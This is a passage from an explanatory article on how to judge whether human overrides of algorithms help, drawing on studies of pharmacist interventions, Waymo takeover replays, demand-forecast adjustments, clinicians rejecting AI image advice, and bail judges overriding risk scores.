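Hindsight bias can also affect the ratings, because people who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. A rater who reads that the enoxaparin patient was fine on day 7 may decide that he was never in much danger, even though he received only the reduced dose. The simplest protection is to hide the outcome from raters. It would also help to show them the original and corrected orders unlabeled and in random sequence, since knowing that a colleague stepped in already suggests that something was wrong.

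Hospitals could test their raters' probabilities against real outcomes in cases where a recommendation was not accepted. Leipzig had about 3,500 unaccepted recommendations in the year of the study. If raters gave a group of such cases a 40% chance of harm and only 5% of the patients came to harm, the ratings would look far too high. The test is imperfect because doctors presumably reject the advice that seems least necessary.

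Randomised trials support the claim that pharmacists' services as a whole prevent harm, and they are stronger evidence than any rating. Borella and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 such trials in which pharmacists' interventions lowered the risk of adverse drug events by about 14%. However, the trials can't identify which patients benefited.

### Replaying a driver's takeover

Waymo had a similar problem when it tested its cars with trained drivers behind the wheel. If a driver took over and nothing happened, the company wanted to know whether its software would have crashed. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how it replayed each takeover:

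1. Engineers load the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor data. They run the software version that was in the car that day and simulate the next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car would at any point occupy the same space as another road user, whose movements they take from the recording.
3. If the paths overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react, including the time needed to respond and the ability to brake or swerve.
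4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because other people reacted to what the driver did. Suppose the software starts to brake for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the driver takes over and keeps going, so the car behind has no reason to slow down. In a replay that repeats the recorded path of the car behind, that car would run into the braking Waymo car, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

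Using the original software version also matters because Waymo's engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, which would have performed unrealistically well on the same cases.

The data covered just over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all driven in 2019 with a test driver. Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. None would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Five of the simulated contacts and three of the actual ones were serious enough to set off an airbag.

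### Did the drivers prevent 62% of contacts?

The test drivers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57%. Schwall and colleagues counted 29 contacts as simulated, which would give 62%, but two of those were real collisions that happened after the driver had taken over. They counted these two as simulated because the replay showed a somewhat worse crash without the takeover, so the drivers made the collisions milder but did not prevent them.

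Even this figure depends on how the simulated road users behave. In one replay, a car drives the wrong way down the road at night. The Waymo car stops in its lane and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve. This is plausible, but if the driver had swerved, there might have been no collision to prevent. The model also gives only one reaction to each situation, whereas real people react differently from one another and are sometimes looking at their phones.

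Missed contacts could be a larger source of error. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. If that rate holds for these miles, there were at least 27,000 takeovers, and a simulation that wrongly showed no contact for one takeover in a thousand would have missed another 27 contacts.

The count also has no category for contacts that a takeover caused. A driver who grabs the wheel and brakes sharply may be hit from behind when the software would have driven on safely. Any such contact is included in the 20 real ones and looks like a failure of the car. The table uses invented error rates to show how much these problems could matter.

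| Assumption | Contacts with drivers | Contacts without drivers | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replays are right and takeovers caused no contacts | 20 | 47 | 57% |
| 9 of the 27 simulated contacts would not have happened | 20 | 38 | 47% |
| The replays missed 27 contacts | 20 | 74 | 73% |
| Takeovers caused 3 of the 20 real contacts | 20 | 44 | 55% |

The drivers very probably prevented many contacts, but the data do not support a figure as exact as 62%. Waymo wanted to know how its software would perform alone, and did not publish the data to support such a figure. Schwall and colleagues warn that the simulations are informative but not definitive. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, add that engineers must check a simulation against the real vehicle, for example by confirming that the simulated car brakes as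 hard as the real one.

### How Waymo's safety is measured now

When no one is behind the wheel, there are no such takeovers to replay. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo's report on its first million driverless miles therefore used only the 20 contacts that actually happened. Waymo still uses replays, along with other tests, to judge new software before release.

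The main evidence on driverless operation is now a comparison of crash rates. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure is adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

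With crash rates, nobody has to guess how a particular stranger would have reacted. But the rates give no information about individual cases, and the comparison is with ordinary human drivers rather than the same car without a correction. A company that wants to know whether a particular employee was right to stop an AI system still needs a rating or a replay.

### Choosing between rating and replay

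| | Expert rating | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The original proposal, the facts known at the time and several raters who have not seen the outcome | A full recording up to the correction, the same software version and a tested model of what happens next |
| Effort | Under a minute per case for most of the German pharmacists | A team of engineers and a simulator |
| Where it works best | Slow or complicated consequences, such as the effects of a drug | Consequences that follow within seconds |
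| Where it fails | Raters disagree, or have never seen this kind of error | Other people's reactions decide the result |
| Harm caused by the correction | CLEO has a score for it, but the Nesbit formula does not | Visible only if someone also replays the cases that went badly |

A replay would help little in the case of the enoxaparin patient. Rerunning the hospital's dosing program would only reproduce the proposal already in the record. To learn whether the man would have bled, the hospital would need a reliable model of his body over several days.

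When a person stops an AI agent just before it deletes the wrong files, engineers can let the agent carry on in an isolated copy of the system and see whether it deletes them. They should do this several times, because an agent may act differently on each run. If it deletes the files in eight runs out of ten, they can estimate the probability of deletion without relying on anyone's opinion. An expert would still have to judge how much damage the deletion would have done, since someone might have restored the files from a backup the next morning.

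## Do human overrides improve results when every outcome is later known?

Hospitals and Waymo had to estimate what would have happened without a correction. Demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell, can often find out from sales records. If a program forecasts sales of 500 units for March and a planner changes the figure to 460, the March sales show how far off each number was. This works as long as the company keeps both numbers and the forecast doesn't itself affect how much customers want to buy.

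### Forecast value added

The usual score for such an adjustment is its forecast value added:

forecast value added = error of the computed forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

A positive score means the planner brought the forecast closer to the actual outcome. In the first example below, the bakery manager who ordered 600 loaves for the street festival had 40 left at closing, so customers wanted 560. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the second set of figures as an example of an adjustment in the wrong direction. The third set is invented.

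| Forecast | Computed | Adjusted | Actual | Computed error | Adjusted error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 400 | 600 | 560 | 160 | 40 | +120 |
| Fildes and Goodwin's example | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Batteries | 500 | 460 | 470 | 30 | 10 | +20 |

In the second case, the computed forecast was already too high and the planner raised it further, which always adds to the error. The three adjustments together removed 90 units of error, but the adjustment for loaves removed more than that on its own. Analysts often express each error as a percentage of actual sales so that high-volume products don't dominate. On that measure, the adjustments reduced error by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

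If the bakery had sold all 600 loaves, the manager would know only that customers wanted at least 600. That is a mild form of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions.

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps the forecast from every stage and compares errors only between forecasts for the same product, starting date and time ahead. It also warns against ranking reviewers by the results alone, because a company may assign difficult products to particular people. A reviewer who handles new drugs could have larger errors than one who handles aspirin and still be the better forecaster.

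### What 147,000 forecasts showed

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, applying the same method to each. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (a tendency to err in one direction) for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse. Downward adjustments typically improved it, particularly when large.

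The best explanation for the difference between upward and downward adjustments is optimism. For a 2007 study, Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain, interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings. At the three companies that were not retailers, more than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. The researchers looked for evidence that planners had merely misjudged when a promotion would take effect and found none. They concluded that planners expected too much from promotions and price cuts, partly because they shared the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Planners seemed more realistic when they expected bad news.

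Adjustments at these three companies lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend banning upward adjustments, since promotions sometimes raise sales and the program may have no information about them. They suggest leaving out small changes, which barely affected accuracy. Some planners seemed to make these mainly to show that they were doing their job.

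In the 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the program lacked, which is the usual argument for letting them change its forecasts. Planners appeared to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), a talk on the same data, mentions a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that prompts adjustments. For example, if a storm kept shoppers at home in February, a planner who cut the March forecast in response would be treating a one-time event as a trend.

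This doesn't mean that the planners knew nothing useful, since they may have had good information and exaggerated its effect. Fildes and colleagues improved the adjusted forecasts by statistically correcting their bias. If a planner's forecasts for promotions are usually 10% too high, for example, the company can take 10% off and still benefit from knowing that there is a promotion. (It can also show planners their scores, but that is a question of feedback.)

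AI systems now make some of these adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has an AI agent revise a computed forecast, and the agent must support each change with evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026), another automated method, sometimes makes the familiar mistakes of adjusting in the wrong direction or changing a forecast that was already close. In many of these cases, similar past periods had supported the adjustment. A single negative score is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement, whether a person or a program made the change.

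### When accuracy and profit disagree

At the fourth company in Fildes and Goodwin's study, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales, so they might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 to cover an unusually busy week. The "forecast value added" measure counted this safety margin as error.

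The company could not have told from its profits whether the overrides helped, because once a shop has stocked 550 units, nobody can see what it would have earned with 500. To find out, a company has to let overrides take effect in some cases and block them in others.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment at a chain of car-parts shops that used a program to manage inventory from demand forecasts. The experiment covered 17,476 parts overseen by 24 merchants. The merchants' changes to the forecasts took effect for one group of parts, while the program used the computed forecasts for the other. The groups had similar profit margins, stock levels, supplier sizes and shares of new products beforehand, so the second group gives a good estimate of what would have happened to the first without overrides. Allowing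 overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

Most of the gain came from a small share of the parts. In their appendix, Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by how much gross margin each had earned the year before. The top tenth produced 66% of the gain, and the top fifth produced 97%. Overrides lowered profit in three of the four lowest tenths. The merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake.

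An invented example shows how overrides can raise profit while making forecasts less accurate. A shop earns $60 on each alternator and $1 on each pack of fuses:

| | Customers want | Computed forecast | Adjusted forecast | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternators | 5 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Packs of fuses | 20 | 20 | 26 | −6 |

The adjustments increase the total error by four units, but the shop sells two more alternators and earns $120 more, minus the small cost of storing six packs of fuses. The direction of an error also matters, because having one part too few usually costs the shop more than having one too many. A driver whose car won't start will go to another shop rather than wait for a delivery.

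In the experiment, overrides raised profit significantly more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones. But the improvement in accuracy was about the same for both and too small to distinguish from chance.

Kesavan and colleagues also explain why merchants with useful private information can still make forecasts less accurate. Let e be the error in the computed forecast and h the change the merchant makes. If the merchant's changes average close to zero, as they did here, what matters is how widely the errors vary:

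variance of the new error = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h)

The term var(h) is the extra variation that merchants add by changing forecasts. The covariance, cov(e, h), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Merchants reduce the variance only if the covariance is negative and twice its size is larger than var(h). In the experiment, var(h) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something that the program didn't, but their changes would have added more noise than they removed.

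### Overriding decisions and prices

An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite result. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a program chose weak products to remove from the shelves, and the merchants rejected more than half of its choices. The researchers randomly assigned shops to two groups, and the company followed the merchants' overrides in one group and ignored them in the other. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

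However, the overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts new to the market. A program has little sales history for a new part, while merchants can ask suppliers how it is selling elsewhere. The overall result was negative because the great majority of parts were older. In the later experiment, overrides also made forecasts much more accurate for new parts and hardly changed them for established ones.

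The merchants in 2020 overrode the program's final decisions, whereas in the later experiment they changed the forecasts and let the program work out the stock. This difference might explain why the later overrides did better, but the programs also differed, so we can't be sure from this comparison.

Companies can also block only some overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where managers can replace the prices that a program sets. In the first experiment, with 32,000 products, they used predicted profit margins to identify the managers' least promising price changes, and blocking these raised profit. In a second experiment, with 650,000 products, blocking all of the managers' price changes cut revenue and had no significant effect on profit on average, although the changes that the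 researchers had predicted to do well did raise profit.

### Rejecting AI advice on ear images

Researchers can also score diagnoses against a known answer in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret stored images. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 pictures of eardrums to three professors and ten trainee doctors (residents). Each clinician diagnosed every picture as a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same pictures again with an AI system's suggestions.

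In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI system's. The researchers counted the advice as accepted if the clinician's second diagnosis matched it and rejected otherwise.

| | Correct after accepting the advice | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 |
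| All | 379 of 395 (95.9%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

The clinicians may have rejected the AI system's advice on the hardest images, so the 31.7% doesn't by itself show that rejecting it was a mistake. A fairer comparison is with the AI system's own accuracy in the same 104 cases. It was wrong about five of the 100 images, which makes 65 of the 1,300 assessments. Clinicians accepted its wrong advice 16 times, so it was wrong in at most 49 of the rejected cases and right in at least 55. The clinicians were right in 33, and in each of those they avoided an AI error. Overall, they were right 64% of the time alone and 90% with the AI system, which was right 95% of the time by itself.

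The junior residents' rejections had the worst results, but experience does not always prevent mistaken overrides. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even when shown correct advice.

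The ear study differed from clinical practice in ways that affect this result. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, so the hardest cases are probably missing, and they left out completely healthy ears. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The study did not measure whether better diagnoses would improve health.

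All the clinicians also did the two sessions in the same order, so they may have improved for reasons other than the advice. Their diagnoses vary from day to day. In 33 assessments, a clinician changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI system had agreed with the correct one.

Clinicians in the study saw the same still pictures as the AI system. In a clinic, a doctor can also move the instrument for a better view, ask how long the ear has hurt and test the patient's hearing. This extra information is the main reason to expect a doctor's override to be right when the AI system is wrong, so its absence is the study's most important difference from a clinic for judging overrides.

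### Testing whether experts know something extra

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts have such information, which comparing accuracy doesn't show. The paper applies the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula based on nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score leaves out whether the patient is on blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

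The test has four steps:

1. Pair patients whose nine facts are identical or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count how many decisions are wrong after the swaps.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have the same nine recorded facts. The doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who recovers. If these decisions were swapped, both would be wrong. A doctor who relied only on the nine facts could have treated the two patients differently only by chance, so over many such pairs, swaps would improve results about as often as they worsened them. In statistical terms, this is a test of whether decisions and outcomes are independent among patients with the same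 recorded data.

Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. They counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It made no difference in the rest, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, a result this one-sided would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

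Yet the doctors were less accurate than simple rules based on the score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors lost accuracy mainly by admitting many patients who didn't need to be admitted, presumably because sending home someone who is bleeding badly is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. This caution doesn't affect the test, since swapping two decisions leaves the number of admissions unchanged. The test depends only on whether the doctors chose the right patient within a pair. An expert can also use the recorded facts less precisely than a formula and still notice something the formula leaves out.

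The test can detect extra information without showing that the information improves predictions much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur and colleagues sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple prediction programs could not divide further. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

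The doctors' judgement was more useful in some groups than in others. Under one rule, doctors would decide only in the group where their judgement added most, and the program would handle the other 86% of patients. Among patients who didn't need admission, this would reduce the share admitted from 77% to 54%. But it would admit only 97.4% of those who did need it, and the guidelines require at least 99%.

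The result also depends on the program's inputs. If the doctors' advantage came from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the inputs, and the advantage might disappear. Experts could also fail the test only because too few of their cases were similar enough to pair.

The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the predicted outcome, but college advisers, for example, are trying to change it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University who used a program that predicted which students were at risk. They proved that data on students, advice and results alone cannot establish that advisers used private knowledge to help. If students who were told to see their instructor later got low grades, the advice may have been bad, or the advisers may have spotted the students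 who were already in trouble.

The adapted test picked out five of the 20 kinds of action that advisers could record. To learn the reasons for these actions, Schechtman and colleagues read the advisers' notes and found mentions of money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that the program had no data on. In one case that inspired an example in the paper, a student had a medical condition that made walking long distances hard, so the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together.

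## How are overrides judged when the decision itself hides the outcome?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can wait for trial at home or must stay in jail. Many courts give the judge a computed risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may override. The score predicts whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Court records eventually show whether a released defendant did so, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

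Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label". Demand planners could test both the computed and the adjusted forecast against the month's sales. But when a judge jails someone against a program's advice, no one can see how that person would have behaved if released, so neither the advice nor the override can be tested.

### How unseen cases change the verdict

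Suppose a program recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants. The judge also releases 80, but she jails ten people the program recommended releasing and releases ten it recommended jailing. Twelve of the 80 people she releases miss court, nine from the 70 the program also recommended releasing and three from the ten it recommended jailing. Had she followed the program, the ten people she jailed would have been released instead of the ten she released against its advice.

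| Jailed against advice who would have missed court | Missed court with her overrides | Missed court if she had followed the program | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 more |
| 3 of 10 | 12 | 12 | none |
| 6 of 10 | 12 | 15 | 3 fewer |

The court's records are the same in all three rows. More cases of the same kind would not help, since no one can observe what a person jailed by an override would have done if released. An analyst also cannot assume that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. The judge may have jailed them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat mentioned in the police report.

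### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Hospitals usually have an outcome for every patient, but treatment may have changed it. In another invented case, a program warns doctors that 100 patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without treatment, 40 of them would become critically ill. The doctors treat all 100, which prevents critical illness in 30 of the 40. The records then show 100 warnings and 10 critically ill patients, so the program appears to have raised 90 false alarms when it actually raised 60.

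A doctor who trusts those records may start to override correct warnings, and retraining the program on the records will teach it that the 30 rescued patients were never at risk. When doctors ignore a warning, the outcome does show what happens without treatment, but the ignored warnings are probably the least convincing ones, like the pharmacists' advice that doctors rejected.

### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

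*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes for a group of defendants. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's program gave points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and it recommended jail for the riskiest 16% of cases. Judges overrode the recommendation in 54% of those cases and in 12% of the others.

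A judge can override a program simply because she wants to release more people, without disagreeing about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = M − A

M is the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, meaning that they missed court or were under arrest again before their case ended. A is the share who would have done so if the judge had released the same number of people in order of their risk scores, starting with the lowest. A positive result means that the judge did worse than the program. M is in the court records, but A is not, because judges jailed some of the low-scoring people. The method estimates A as follows:

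1. Within a given shift, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so the judges see similar defendants. They differ in how many they release, from just over 70% to more than 95%.
2. The researchers take all defendants with scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculate the share released and the misconduct rate among those released, and plot the two figures as a point.
3. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so the line's value there estimates misconduct for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.
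4. They repeat this with other cutoffs, which gives a value of A for every release rate in the data.
5. They subtract A from M for each judge and, after allowing for chance, estimate the share of judges with a positive result.

The line reached 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the about 84.5% whom the program recommended releasing. A judge who released the same share, and whose released defendants had a misconduct rate of 17%, would therefore have done 3.2 percentage points worse than the program.

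### What the method assumes

Without the extended line, Angelova and colleagues would have had to assume first that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the program could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The line usually doesn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and then the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the program.

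The method also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in this city requires. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has small children would look like a poor predictor. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

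But judges seem to respond to other pressures. A later study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election followed advice to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

### The 90% and the 10%

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, more than the 14.7% expected if the judges had released everyone.

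To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers split the 62 into two groups. They classed a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the program was below 90%. This standard is generous, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the program. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the program's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above it.

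Both groups overrode the program about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked alike on the facts the program used. Experience, politics and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group someone was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The groups differed in how they used information the program lacked. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges were 5.6 percentage points less likely to release the other defendants they saw over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. In a survey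 of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and part of it has another explanation. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions when they released someone. If those conditions keep people out of trouble, some of the judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at helping people after release.

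### Showing the score in only half the cases

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment without needing to extrapolate. The assessment is a risk score based on age and criminal history, and it comes with a recommendation. The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail.

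*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout of the score and recommendation only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job or family.

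*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used this design to compare a judge without the printout (human alone), a judge with it (human with AI) and AI alone. "AI alone" means following the score's recommendation in every case, which nobody did. The sample was 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the full trial.

The study counted two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or can impose cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind. Even when people pay bail and go home, their behaviour doesn't reveal what they would have done on a signature bond.

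The trial can still measure whether the score changed the number of unnecessary bail decisions. These counts come from the earlier paper by Imai and colleagues, which used a slightly older version of the data:

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
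| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Call people harmless if they would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because case numbers sorted the defendants into groups essentially at random, the share of harmless people should be the same in both columns, and

share harmless = harmless with a signature bond + harmless with cash bail

When the judge had the score, the share of harmless people with a signature bond was 0.7 points higher. The share of harmless people with cash bail must therefore have been 0.7 points lower, although its size is unknown both with and without the score. Adding the 1.1-point drop in the other error gives a total improvement of 1.7 points, after rounding.

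A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and also found no significant improvement in either kind of error, although the judge agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But their *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* calculates that a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

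The comparison assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision and that seeing one defendant's score doesn't change the judge's decision about the next. It requires no assumption about what the judge knew or cared about.

### Why AI alone gives only a range

The score is available for every case, so researchers can see where following it would have changed the decision. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Imai (2025) gives the counts for the cases in which the judge did not see the score:

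| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score agree in 659 cases, so those cases can't favour either. In the 195 cases where only the score recommended cash bail, the records show how the defendant behaved on a signature bond. In the other 89, only the judge chose cash bail, so nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The judge was right in all 89 if every one of those defendants would have committed a new crime, and the score was right in all 89 if none would have. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range almost 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow this range by also using the cases in which the judge saw the score.

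Such a range, which statisticians call bounds, can still settle some questions. Suppose 110 of the 195 people stayed out of trouble. Following the score would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on all 110, and could have spared at most 89 others. It would therefore have led to more unnecessary bail, whatever those 89 would have done.

The actual result was of this kind. Following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, with or without the printout. For signature bonds followed by a new crime, the differences between the score and the judge alone were generally not significant. The choice between them then depends on how bad each error is:

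expected loss = share of signature bonds followed by a new crime + L × share of unnecessary cash bail

The judge alone was the better choice if an unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Below that threshold, the data did not show which choice was better.

The same method works for any rule researchers can apply to the recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case from the score's inputs, and it too would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 is old, so this is weak evidence about current models. They also tested a rule of never imposing cash bail, which did better than the judge if one counts an unnecessary cash bail as more than roughly twice as bad as a new crime.

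The final report on the whole trial had similar results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations, but 28% of defendants committed new crimes when the score was available and 27% when it was not. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on courts and likewise concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

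### Why the verdicts on judges differ

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their program, while the judge in Dane County made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the score would have. These results don't contradict each other, partly because the studies treat harshness differently. In the 943 cases decided without the printout, the Dane County score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and the judge imposed it on 25%. A score that ranked defendants as well as the judge did would still produce more unnecessary bail if it recommended bail that much more often. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by comparing judge and program at the same release rate.

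The programs also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own program and tested it on local defendants, and its scores predicted misconduct well. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones. Griffin and colleagues think the score's weak predictions probably help explain why it had no effect on outcomes. They also attribute this to bail rarely changing behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not with low cash bail.

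The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. The Dane County judge had the police account and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. Those sources should have made it easier to notice something the score left out, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that the judge's overrides of the recommendations were correct.

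### Groups, individual judges and single overrides

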